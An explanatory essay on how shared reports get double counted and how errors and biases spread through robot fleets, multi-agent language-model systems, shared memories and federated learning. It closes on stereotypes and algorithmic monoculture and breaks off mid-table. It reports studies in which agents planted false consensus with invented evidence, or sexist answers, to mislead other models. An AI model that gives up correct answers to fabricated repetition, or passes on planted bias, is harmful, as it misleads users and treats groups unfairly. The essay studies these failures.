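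Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, describe how data that a robot has sent out can return to it, which roboticists call rumour propagation. Researchers who study online ratings call the same problem data incest. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, illustrate it with a diner who posts a poor rating of a restaurant. The rating influences a second diner, who also posts a poor one. The first diner sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation and posts another. The site now shows three poor ratings, although the second partly reflects the first and the third adds no new information.

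### One report counted three times

Suppose 5% of a city's streets are dangerous, and a robot is four times as likely to report trouble on a dangerous street as on a safe one. When robot 17 reports trouble on Mill Street, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the street is dangerous by this likelihood ratio of 4. The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and become 4 to 19, which is a probability of about 17%.

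Now suppose the report reaches the fleet's route planner in three ways: from robot 17 itself, from a map supplier that copied it, and from an insurer that bought the supplier's data. If the planner treats these as three independent reports, it multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds become 64 to 19, and the probability rises to 77%. With five copies it would reach 98%.

If three robots had each run into trouble of their own, 77% would be the right answer. The planner calculates correctly but wrongly treats the reports as independent. Copying probably also pushes labels towards danger more often than towards safety, because agents have more reason to pass on news of an accident than of an uneventful trip.

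### Subtracting what the sources share

An agent that knows what its sources have in common can remove the overlap exactly. For two agents, a and b, Funk and colleagues write the rule as

combined belief ∝ (belief of a × belief of b) / (belief based on the data they share)

Suppose robots A and B have both received robot 17's report, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. Each has since made its own observation, A's with a ratio of 2 and B's with a ratio of 3, so A's combined ratio is 8 and B's is 12. Multiplying these together gives 96 and a probability of 83%, but that counts robot 17's report twice. Dividing by 4 to remove the duplicate gives 24 and the correct probability of 56%.

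The division requires A and B to know that they both relied on robot 17. Funk and colleagues note that tracking shared sources can be cumbersome in a large network, and that the alternative is to restrict how agents may be connected.

In *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015) show how an administrator can do the subtraction for a whole network. They draw a graph with a point for each agent at each time and an arrow wherever one agent's rating reached another. From the arrows alone, they calculate a weight for every earlier opinion, and the administrator adds up the weighted logarithms of those opinions. In the restaurant example, the second diner's opinion gets a weight of 1 and the first diner's earlier rating gets 0, because the second opinion already includes it.

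In other networks a weight can be negative. Suppose robot 17's report reaches both the map supplier and the insurer, each adds its own evidence, and the planner reads both results. The correct total is the supplier's evidence plus the insurer's minus robot 17's, which both include, so the weights are 1, 1 and −1. The planner can subtract robot 17's report only if it also receives that report directly. Otherwise it cannot exactly separate the shared evidence from what the supplier and insurer each added.

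The method also assumes that the administrator knows every arrow in the graph. A company can log the messages between its own robots, but it will rarely know where an outside supplier got its warnings.

### Covariance intersection and the cost of caution

When nobody knows how much two sources overlap, a fleet can assume the worst. The standard way to do this is covariance intersection. Suppose two robots estimate the position of a hazard along a street. Their estimates are m₁ and m₂, with variances v₁ and v₂. A larger variance means a less certain estimate. Covariance intersection combines them with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

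1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

m = v × (ωm₁/v₁ + (1 − ω)m₂/v₂)

Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds 1/v₁ and 1/v₂ without weights. Covariance intersection weights them by ω and 1 − ω, which add up to 1, so a second copy of an estimate cannot add certainty. For two copies of an estimate with a variance of 4, ordinary fusion gives 1/v = 1/4 + 1/4, which wrongly lowers the variance to 2. Covariance intersection gives 1/v = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4 = 1/4, so the variance stays at 4 whatever the value of ω. For estimates with several dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances.

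But the variance also stays at 4 when the two estimates are independent and the correct variance would be 2. This loss of precision grows with the size of the fleet.

| What the fleet combines | Correct variance | Ordinary fusion | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one estimate | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Two independent estimates | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 copies of one estimate | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |
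| 100 independent estimates | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4 |

If the unit is metres, 100 independent robots could locate the hazard to within about 20 centimetres, but covariance intersection would leave the typical error at two metres. A version of the rule for probabilities has the same drawback. It would correctly keep Mill Street at 17% after three copies of one report, but it would also keep it at 17% after three robots had each run into trouble there, when the answer should be 77%. Neither rule corrects a false report. If robot 17 was wrong, the combined estimate is just as wrong, though without the false confidence.

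A fleet can recover some precision if parts of the problem are known to be unrelated. In an example from Funk and colleagues, one robot estimates a target's position with variances of 3 from east to west and 1 from north to south, and another with variances of 1 and 4. Combining the estimates with a single weight gives variances of about 1.6 and 1.5. If errors in the two directions are independent, the robots can use a separate weight for each direction and get a variance of 1 in both. In a simulation with 16 robots and 20 targets, separate weights reduced the average error by 33%.

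*Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (Cao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses covariance intersection in a team of drones that search for moving targets. Each drone keeps its own map and regularly sends it to the others. In simulations, the drones' own maps had an average uncertainty at the targets of 0.693 with two drones, 0.660 with three and 0.655 with five, so adding drones hardly helped. With a central map that used every measurement once, uncertainty fell from 0.582 to 0.524 and then 0.457. Sending maps at every step instead of every third one made almost no difference, so infrequent messages were not the main problem, although the two versions also flew different routes.

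Cautious sharing was still better than none. Three drones that exchanged no maps had an uncertainty of 0.756. In an outdoor test with two real drones, the first drone's initial sighting of a person appeared on the second drone's map 65 seconds before the second drone's own camera detected anyone. The test was a single flight with no comparison, so it shows only that the method can work outside a simulation.

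### Information cascades

Agents can also copy each other without miscounting anything. Suppose a street is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each robot gets a private sensor reading that is right 70% of the time. The robots decide one after another whether to avoid the street. Each can see the earlier decisions but not the readings behind them.

The first robot follows its own reading. The second does the same, because if its reading conflicts with the first robot's decision, the evidence is balanced and we can assume it trusts its own sensor. If both avoid the street, the third robot can infer two readings of danger. Even if its own reading is "safe", that cancels only one of them and the probability of danger is still 70%, so it avoids the street too. The fourth robot learns nothing from the third's decision, since the third would have stayed away whatever its sensor showed.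 The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every robot after it.

Economists call a run of identical decisions a herd, and they say an information cascade has started when the shared belief stops changing. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles cite a theorem that, if the number of possible readings and decisions is limited, a cascade is certain to start after a finite number of decisions. The cascade can easily favor the wrong decision. In the example, the first two readings are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49%. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two robots start afresh. The fleet therefore settles on the wrong decision in 9/58 of cases, about 16%. If 100 robots had shared their readings and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

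Each robot in the cascade reasons correctly from what it can see. Double counting begins when someone reads the finished record and treats 100 decisions to avoid the street as 100 pieces of evidence, when perhaps only the first two reflect a sensor reading. The number of agents that agree is therefore of little use unless the store also records how many of them decided before seeing the others' decisions.

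### Pairs of students

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles looked for both patterns in an experiment that psychologists at the University of British Columbia ran in 2013. In each of 1,658 trials, two students judged which of two grids had circles with the larger average diameter. The averages differed by only 4% to 8%. The students took turns answering, and each could see their own last answer and their partner's. A trial ended when neither had changed their answer for three rounds.

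The pairs ended up agreeing in 66% of trials. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles call this herding, but some of the agreement would have happened anyway. They estimated that a student's own impression was right about 60% of the time, and two people with that accuracy who never communicated would agree in about 52% of trials.

In 79% of trials, one student's answer influenced, or could have influenced, the partner's next answer, which then came back to the first student as apparent confirmation. In 21% of trials, this happened and at least one student also changed an answer. The students didn't record their private impressions, so nobody can tell whether they changed their minds because of double counting, legitimate learning from a partner, or another look at the circles. The experiment shows that the conditions for data incest arise easily between two people, but it doesn't measure how much harm results.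 The 1,658 trials also all came from the same 36 students, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

### Language models that yield to repetition

Language-model agents often communicate in confident text that may reveal little about where a claim came from. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents give up correct answers when others repeat a false one. They gave 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading a conversation in which other agents supported the same wrong answer with invented evidence. In a further test, the model answered later with only a short summary of the conversation as its memory.

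The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong for five of the models.

| Model | During the conversation | Later, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

GPT-5 recovered almost completely after the conversation ended, but Claude 3.5 Haiku kept most of its false answers, and Llama did worse from memory than in the conversation. Larger models were not always safer, since among the Qwen3 models the share of correct answers that at least one test overturned rose slightly with size, from 89.3% to 92.2%.

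A second version gave the other agents roles, including an expert and a doubter who is eventually persuaded. During the conversation, this misled nine of the 13 models more than plain repetition did. The results from memory are less clear. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 lost only 1.7% of its correct answers but answered 39% of all questions wrongly. It had answered 18% wrongly on its own, and losing 1.7% of its correct answers would raise that to only 19%, so one of the two figures must be mistaken.

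Adding agents increased their influence, up to a point. A single agent overturned about 37% of the correct answers of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while seven agents overturned about 56%. Seven agents would deserve more weight than one if they had reached their answers separately, but these agents were all instructed to defend the same answer, so their agreement added no evidence. When the agents had roles, the effect peaked at six agents and then declined. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model treats a large, well-coordinated group as less credible, but they did not test this explanation directly.

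Instructions and training can make models more resistant to repetition, but training can also make them reject correct answers. GPT-4o lost 46.0% of its correct answers to plain repetition, but only 17.8% when its instructions told it to settle on its own answer first and to demand good reasons for changing it. When Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model only on examples of resisting false claims, it began to reject true ones as well. When the other agents gave the right answer, it got wrong 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1%. False conversations in roles then misled the model on 21.5% of questions, compared with 99.5% before any training. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

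### How the shape of a network affects a planted bias

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model faced a united group. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, November 2026) studied what happens when only some agents in a network are biased. The researchers tested groups of five agents, all running on the same model. Each group had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital. The researchers replaced selected answers with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, and added an openly sexist reason. They then counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacements.

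The bias spread most easily in a chain, where each agent sees only the previous agent's answer. With Qwen3-8B, the most susceptible of the five models, a biased answer from the first agent changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions, and a biased answer from the second changed about 32% of the third's. In the worst case, the gap between men and women in how often the system recognised a true "yes" widened by 70 percentage points.

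When all five agents could read each other's answers, one to three biased agents had little effect, and even four changed only about 12% of later decisions. In a star network, where four agents communicate through a central one, a biased answer from the central agent changed about 27% of the others' decisions, while one to three biased outer agents had almost no effect.

This seems to favour dense networks, but the groups also differed in when agents first saw each other's answers. In the fully connected groups, every agent decided on its own before reading any other answers, whereas in the chains, every agent after the first saw another agent's answer before making its only decision. The independent first judgement may therefore explain part of the protection. That would fit the cascade example, where the problem arises because robots act on earlier decisions instead of their own readings.

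Relaying the bias through another agent may also have made it harder to spot. In one network, a ring, the fifth agent's answer returned to the first for a final decision. A biased answer from the fifth agent changed about 14% of the final decisions, while one from the fourth, which the fifth then paraphrased, changed about 28%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent could recognise the open sexism but not the paraphrase. Some agents rejected arguments based on gender but still reversed their decision, treating the same education or investment income as convincing for men and insufficient for women.

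In chains and rings, Gemma-4-26B-A4B often changed its decisions away from the planted bias, while Gemma-4-12B changed many decisions in no consistent direction. Gemma-4-12B's changes affected up to 20% of a chain's final decisions but barely moved the gap between men and women, so checking only group averages would have missed them. Letting Qwen3-8B reason at length before answering reduced the effect on fairness. When the researchers planted random answers instead of biased ones, Qwen3-8B still changed many decisions but with little preference for either direction, which suggests that the content of the bias mattered and not just the disturbance. The planted reasons were unusually blatant, and subtler ones might spread differently.

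### Habits and rules that return through memory

A bias can also spread to agents that never communicate directly if they read the same stored memories. Liu tested this in *Memory Contagion* (June 2026). One agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that preferred long answers chose which one to store. A second agent then read the stored answers before answering new questions. Liu measured how much the second agent's answer scores differed from those of an agent that had read an unbiased store.

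With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the difference was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10), so the preference for length had spread. The difference was detectable even when only 20% of the memories were biased. When a language model first summarised the memories, the difference fell to 2.03, probably because summarising shortens text. The difference was zero with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

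Liu repeated the test with an evaluator that preferred appeals to authority, such as "studies show". This bias did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract still lists a large effect of 11.45 for authority, but that figure comes from one early run that Liu could not reproduce. The null result is also limited, because in some of the tests the evaluator gave similar scores to answers with many and few appeals to authority, so the stored memories may have carried little of the bias. The only firm finding is that one older model picked up one habit of style. Liu did not test whether a false claim about a place or person would spread.

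A mistaken rule can shape the experience from which agents learn their next rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. An agent follows a faulty rule and stores a record of what it did. Later, it studies that record and derives a new rule with the same fault. The new rule looks like a lesson from fresh experience, but both rules come from the same mistake, and deleting the first would leave the second in place.

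In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported tests of three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science. Over ten rounds, the agents practised on training tasks and added to their memory. Agents that stored only records of their attempts succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for those that stored only the rules they had derived and 49.3% for those that stored both. Agents that stored records, wrote advice for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded the advice afterwards succeeded on 59.9%.

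That last group also had a method for choosing what kind of advice to write, so discarding the advice may not explain the whole difference. A narrower test compared agents that wrote advice the same way but either discarded or kept it. Agents that discarded it did better in all four comparisons. With Llama-4-Scout, success on household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded its advice and 26.7% when it kept it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

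These results show that keeping derived rules can hurt, but not that reproduced errors are the reason. To look for reproduced errors, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they had used it. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, and in one setting the difference was 55 percentage points. This pattern is consistent with reproduction but does not prove it, because agents may retrieve certain rules for harder tasks. The paper also does not give the number of rules in each group.

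Stored rules can help agents when the rules are correct. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with faulty ones. The difference between no rules and faulty rules is about one task. Checking rules before storing them had mixed results in online shopping. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules, agents that relied on stored rules improved their success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the screened rules to agents that normally discarded their advice lowered their success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

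### Tracing entries in a shared store

Correcting double counting exactly requires a store that can trace each entry to its source. Margalit and colleagues call the loss of this source information "provenance collapse", one of four failures they identify in memories that many agents share. The others are entries that leak to agents without permission to read them, updates that reach some agents late, and contradictory entries that remain side by side. They tested for all four on MemClaw, a commercial memory service from the company where several of them work.

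The researchers wrote 50 chains of four entries, with each entry derived from the one before, and could trace every chain back to its start with the right writer at each step. But their test software had recorded the links between entries, so the result shows that the service keeps provenance when agents supply it, not whether language-model agents would reliably note that a warning came from someone else. The chains also had no branches, so the researchers did not test whether the service could reveal that two entries share a hidden source.

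New entries became searchable almost immediately in all eight timed tests. The leak test showed that an agent without permission to read another fleet's entries could still open one if it had the entry's identifier. The operators fixed this the next day, and all 36 further attempts failed.

The test of contradictions showed that MemClaw's filter for near-duplicates can also reject contradictions, a problem that bears directly on double counting. A separate check marks an older entry as outdated when a newer one contradicts it, and it worked in all 90 cases where both entries got into the store. But the filter ran first and rejected 206 of the 400 entries before they reached the check. Some of these were real duplicates, because the test sentences were not varied enough, though Margalit and colleagues could not say how many. Others were contradictions that differed from the earlier entry by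 only a word or two.

A filter that compares wording can therefore reject new information and accept repetition. "Mill Street is unsafe for robots" and "Mill Street is safe for robots" are worded almost identically, so the filter might reject the correction as a duplicate. It could also accept an insurer's paraphrase of robot 17's report as new. If the paraphrase is dated to when the insurer wrote it rather than to the accident, a rule that prefers newer entries could let it replace a more recent observation that the street is safe.

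## How labels on places become beliefs about groups

A wrong label on Mill Street that nobody corrects also affects how the fleet treats the people who live there. The fleet can end up treating whole ethnic or social groups differently even if its store lists only streets. Where groups live in separate districts, a label on one district mostly affects one group. A model trained on labelled streets can extend the label to similar streets that no robot has visited. Agents that know which group a person belongs to can also form false beliefs about that group from a small, lopsided sample of encounters.

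### Segregated homes

Suppose a city has 20,000 residents from group A and 80,000 from group B. The delivery company labels one district unsafe and stops serving it. If 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B live there, the ban cuts off 40% of group A and 2.5% of group B. If both groups were spread evenly across the city, the same ban would affect 10% of each.

This can happen even if the label is a random error. When a faulty rule labels many single streets at random, the two groups lose service about equally often. When it labels a whole district, the loss doesn't average out this way, and whichever group lives there bears most of it.

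The label can also produce a false statistic about the group. Suppose members of both groups damage robots equally often, but security robots look for damage only in the labelled district. Group A would then account for about 80% of the discovered incidents, although it makes up 20% of the city. Anyone who divided each group's incidents by its city population would conclude that members of Group A were 16 times as likely to damage a robot. Comparing the two groups' rates within the district would show no difference.

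### Streets that no robot has visited

A fleet that expands into a new area has to guess which streets are risky, and it makes sense to learn from similar streets. If high kerbs broke wheels in the old area, they will probably break wheels in the new one. But a model can also learn to rely on a feature that predicts where the old labels are but doesn't predict danger.

Suppose the fleet covers 40 streets of tower blocks and 60 of terraced houses, and on every street one trip in 500 ends in a damaging accident. Tower blocks have more customers, so each tower-block street has had about 350 visits, compared with 50 for each terraced street. If the software labels a street unsafe after its first accident, the chance of a label is 1 − (499/500)^350, or about 50%, for a tower-block street and about 10% for a terraced one. The fleet therefore labels about 20 tower-block streets and six terraced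 ones.

A model trained on these labels will predict a 50% chance that each tower-block street is unsafe. The company then enters a new area with 50 tower-block streets and 150 terraced ones, and tells its robots to avoid every street where the prediction is above 30%. The robots therefore avoid all 50 tower-block streets. Here is how the decision affects households in the new area if ethnic minorities are more likely to live in tower blocks.

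| | Minority households | Majority households |
|---|---|---|
| On tower-block streets, without deliveries | 1,400 | 600 |
| On terraced streets, with deliveries | 600 | 5,400 |
| Share without deliveries | 70% | 10% |

Housing type has become a proxy for ethnicity because it carries much of the same information. The model never had data on ethnicity, so there is none to remove. Removing housing type might not help either if the model can infer it from building heights or camera images. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* that a robot trained on recordings of how people walk could infer their gender from the paths alone, even if a human could not.

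The error grows if the company stores the predictions as labels and retrains the model on them. The store would then list 70 of 90 tower-block streets (78%) as unsafe, but only six of 210 terraced streets (3%), although no robot had made a new trip. Training on accidents per visit would have avoided the original mistake, since both kinds of street have the same rate.

### Bias that spreads through a shared model

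Some fleets train a shared model without sharing their data. In federated learning, each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the updated parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's predictions. The server averages them and sends the result back for another round. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied how this affects parties whose own data are fairly unbiased.

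Chang and Shokri's main experiments used US census data from 51 parties, the 50 states and Puerto Rico, with 1,000 training records each. The models predicted, for example, whether a person had a high income. Chang and Shokri compared federated training with each party training alone and with central training on everyone's pooled data. They also trained models to judge age from celebrity photographs, which they divided among the parties at random.

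The next table shows the average fairness gap. The fairness gap is the largest difference between groups in how often people with the same true outcome get a positive prediction, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

| Prediction and groups | Each party alone | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Age from photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |
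| Health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

In the paper's table, federated training is more biased than central training for income and the photographs, but not for health coverage or employment, where sharing a model made predictions fairer under both methods. The paper's summary nonetheless describes federated training as more biased without qualification. Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest harm is in the income predictions, where the gap between men and women rose from 0.146 when parties trained alone to 0.198 when they trained together.

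Chang and Shokri traced the source of the income bias by removing one party's update at a time from the average and measuring how the gap changed for the others. The parties whose own models were most biased widened the gap for everyone else throughout training. These parties benefited from taking part because averaging diluted their bias, but the less biased parties ended up with a less fair model than they could have trained alone.

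The bias spread through 104 of the model's 1,792 parameters, about 6%. In each round, the most biased party increased these parameters, which process a person's sex, and the least biased party reduced them. Averaging then undid much of that reduction. When Chang and Shokri multiplied the 104 parameters by 0.1 after training, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by ten raised the gap to 0.96.

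The reason federated training sometimes did worse than central training is less certain. With pooled data, the model relied less on sex as training went on, but in the federated version that reliance hardly changed after 100 rounds and stayed higher. Chang and Shokri suggest that the federated process keeps the model from learning less biased patterns. A few very biased parties probably don't fully explain the difference, because the gap also grew in the photograph dataset, which was divided randomly and should have given all parties similar data.

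The repair worked because sex was an explicit input, so the researchers knew which parameters to shrink. They leave open how to find the relevant parameters when a postcode stands in for race, and how to design federated training that resists the spread in the first place. A delivery fleet would face the harder problem of proxies, since its model might use housing types and camera images but have no explicit input for ethnicity.

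### Stereotypes about groups that do not differ

Agents can form false beliefs about groups without starting from a map or biased data. The hot stove effect explains how a bad experience can end the search for evidence, but a good experience can end it too. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) proposed that stereotypes can arise this way. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske) then tested a richer version of the idea on 1,310 people.

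Participants advised the mayor of an invented city on whom to hire. In each round they filled one job with an applicant from one of four invented groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis, and found out whether that person did well. They earned more money for better recommendations. The 20 jobs ranged from doctor and lawyer to childcare aide and janitor. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but participants were not told this.

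Many participants sorted the groups into different kinds of work. One gave the high-status, high-trust jobs mostly to Aimas and the jobs with neither quality mostly to Rekus, and later rated Aimas as competent and trustworthy and Rekus as neither. In a comparison condition, where participants watched the mayor choose at random, the groups' jobs were more evenly mixed and the groups were rated as more alike.

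Suppose an adviser keeps hiring the same group for one kind of job until someone fails. With a 90% success rate, the first failure comes on the tenth hire on average. A game of 40 rounds with four kinds of job has only about ten openings of each kind, so the adviser may never try another group. Any set of choices produces 36 successes on average, so the adviser can't detect a mistake from the score, but groups that are never tried for the better jobs lose out.

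Participants also generalised to jobs they had not tested. Someone who found that Rekus did well as custodians might then hire them as cashiers and dishwashers, because those jobs seemed similar. The housing model generalised in the same way when it extended a warning to unvisited streets.

In a second experiment with 807 people, Bai and colleagues tried three ways to encourage exploration. They paid a bonus for diverse hiring, lowered everyone's chance of success, or used random travel restrictions to make two of the groups unavailable most of the time. All three made hiring more varied. They also brought the ratings of the groups closer together, but this effect was weaker, so changing what people do may not fully change what they believe. The participants were paid online workers, and professional recruiters might behave differently.

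### Language models in the same game

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave the hiring game to language models, with 30 runs of 40 rounds for each model and type of prompt. They measured the sorting with a stratification index:

index = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs, in bits

Entropy measures how evenly a group's members are spread over the four kinds of job. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly, 1 if each group is split equally between two kinds of job, and 2 if each group gets only one kind.

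Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even. Human participants scored 0.84, the leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than older ones, and Tech Brew reported in July 2026 that this trend held in tests that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results. That helps if the groups differ, but in this experiment the results were random.

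In most cases, the models probably did not just associate certain invented names with certain jobs, because a group that got the doctors' jobs in one run often got the janitors' jobs in another. But when Claude Sonnet 4 answered without written reasoning, its assignments varied much less between runs, so part of its high score of 1.79 may come from the names or the order of the list.

If many hiring agents shared one memory, a single accidental pattern could determine who got which job throughout the city, though the study did not test this. The first few draws from a shared urn can similarly determine where a whole fleet patrols.

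The models explored more when success was rarer. With a success rate of 10% instead of 90%, an adviser that switches after each failure would switch after about one hire. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned in writing, but stayed at 1.23 when it answered directly. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the models' answers more random, had little effect.

A diversity bonus worked best. The first hire from a group for each kind of job earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, and the third earned a third of a point. Almost every model then mixed the groups more evenly than random hiring would, while general appeals to fairness had much less effect. But this shows only that models follow a clear incentive. The index measures hiring rather than belief, so a model could spread the jobs evenly and still describe one group as incompetent. If applicants from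 different groups differed in relevant qualifications, the bonus could also lead to fewer successful hires.

*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026) studied agents that talk to each other. Each agent had a number instead of a name, received random tasks with an 80% chance of success, saw everyone's results and discussed them with the others. Within a single run, agents came to link particular colleagues with particular jobs. These links almost disappeared when averaged over all runs, which again suggests that they arose from chance events within each run.

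In some runs, a "boss" agent then took over and assigned tasks according to past performance. With a boss, the main index of job stereotyping was about 0.9, compared with 0.7 without one, and agents agreed more in their judgements. But the boss always arrived after a phase of random tasks, so a longer shared history may explain part of the increase.

These agents formed opinions even when the tasks were random, so a lack of exploration cannot be the only cause. They also read too much into a few results, and conversation may have spread the mistake. The study is weaker evidence about group stereotypes than its title suggests, because the opinions were about numbered individuals. A language model also did part of the scoring and found stereotypes in 99% to 100% of cases, which makes it hard to tell whether the effect is strong or the evaluator finds stereotypes everywhere.

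### Stereotypes that arrive with the model

A robot may also have a stereotype before its first trip, because the model that controls it learned from human text and images. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew et al., 2022) describes simulations in which a robot arm chose between blocks with pictures of faces on them. In one trial, the instruction was to "pack the criminal block in the brown box", and the robot first chose a block with a Black man's face. Nothing in the pictures identified anyone as a criminal, so the only sensible response was to do nothing.

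*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences in navigation. A simulated robot had to deliver a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two personnel officers, either Tom, who was 25 and Asian, or Mary, who was 55 and American. Their offices were equally far away. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently sent the robot to Mary, which gave her all the extra work.

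The two officers differed in age, sex and origin, so the test cannot show which trait mattered. The models may have inferred that a 55-year-old had more experience, which is a weak but not absurd inference. Two profiles are also too few to show how robots treat a group in general.

A second test is closer to a shared risk label. The robot had to deliver parcels to two people, one with a low complaint rate and one with a high rate. Each model consistently used the same delivery order, but o1's order was the opposite of the one used by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The paper's text and figure caption give conflicting accounts of which models served which person first. As Liu and colleagues note, people's readiness to complain may depend on their cultural background, so a complaint rate can become another proxy.

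They propose adding random errors to sensitive details before the model receives them. Suppose the officers differed in only one trait, and the software reported each officer's trait correctly 70% of the time. A model that always preferred Mary's trait, and chose at random when both profiles looked the same, would send her 70% of the documents instead of all of them. At 50% accuracy, the reported trait would carry no information, so the documents would be split evenly. In the experiments, more random errors led to more equal choices.

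This protects people only if the model cannot infer the sensitive trait from other information. The guarantee for average outcomes assumes that the trait is independent of that information, which is false where neighborhoods are segregated. A delivery robot doesn't need to know a customer's ethnicity, but it does need the address, which can reveal ethnicity in such places. Adding noise to the other information is not a general solution either, since Liu and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect on fairness and could make it worse.

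### When the group statistic is correct

Even if groups really do differ, group membership may be little help in predicting what a person will do. Suppose an accurate survey finds that 2% of group A and 1% of group B ever kick a delivery robot, and that group A makes up 20% of the city and group B the rest. It is then true that people in group A are twice as likely to kick robots. But a fleet that treated everyone in group A warily would be needlessly wary of 98% of them. It would also miss two thirds of the kickers, because group B is four times as large. Group membership explains only about 0.1% of the variation in who kicks robots.

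A little experience with a person is more informative than a statistic about their group. If people who kick robots do so in one encounter in five, then after ten uneventful meetings with someone from group A, the chance that this person is a kicker falls from 2% to about 0.2%, less than a quarter of the 1% chance for a stranger from group B. But to use this evidence, the robots would have to recognise people and keep records of them, which would replace crude judgements about groups with surveillance of individuals.

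A correctly measured difference between groups can also result from where people live. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live on streets with narrow pavements, where robots get in people's way, and the rest live on streets with wide ones. In both groups, seven in 300 residents of narrow-pavement streets kick robots, compared with two in 300 on the wider streets. The overall rates are therefore 2% for group A and 1% for group B. A company that looked only at these averages would become wary of group A, while one that compared streets would teach its robots to leave more room on narrow pavements.

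More information about individuals can reduce an agent's reliance on group labels, but the effect depends on the kind of information. In another test by Wu and colleagues, language models placed refugees from four ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the stratification index for ethnicity by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Claude and Gemini still sorted people by ethnicity more than most other models. The index covered only ethnicity, so some models may have started sorting people by age instead.

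The statistic has legitimate uses. A company that expects 1,000 residents of group A and 1,000 of group B to join its service can plan for about 20 people who kick robots in the first group and ten in the second, and order spare parts accordingly. This works because errors about individuals cancel out in the total. When robots instead lock their lids whenever someone from group A comes near, the errors fall on the 980 people in that group who would never kick one. If the precaution does save money, whether it can be fair to them is a moral question that better data cannot settle.

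## What changes when every agent makes the same mistake about a person

A resident whom one robot treats warily loses little if the next robot treats him normally. But if every robot relies on the same label, they will all treat him warily. Agents' errors are correlated when a mistake by one makes the same mistake by another more likely. A shared list is the extreme case, because one wrong entry misleads every agent that reads it.

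Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to systems that share only some parts, such as training data. They worry that this leads to outcome homogenisation, where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. This can also happen without algorithms, for example if every employer in a town has the same prejudice.

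### Ten shops and one list

Suppose a town has ten shops and 100,000 honest customers who each use all ten. Every shop wrongly flags 1% of the customers as thieves and refuses to serve that 1%.

| Where the errors come from | Total refusals | Customers refused at least once | Customers refused everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent lists | 10,000 | 9,562 | 0 |
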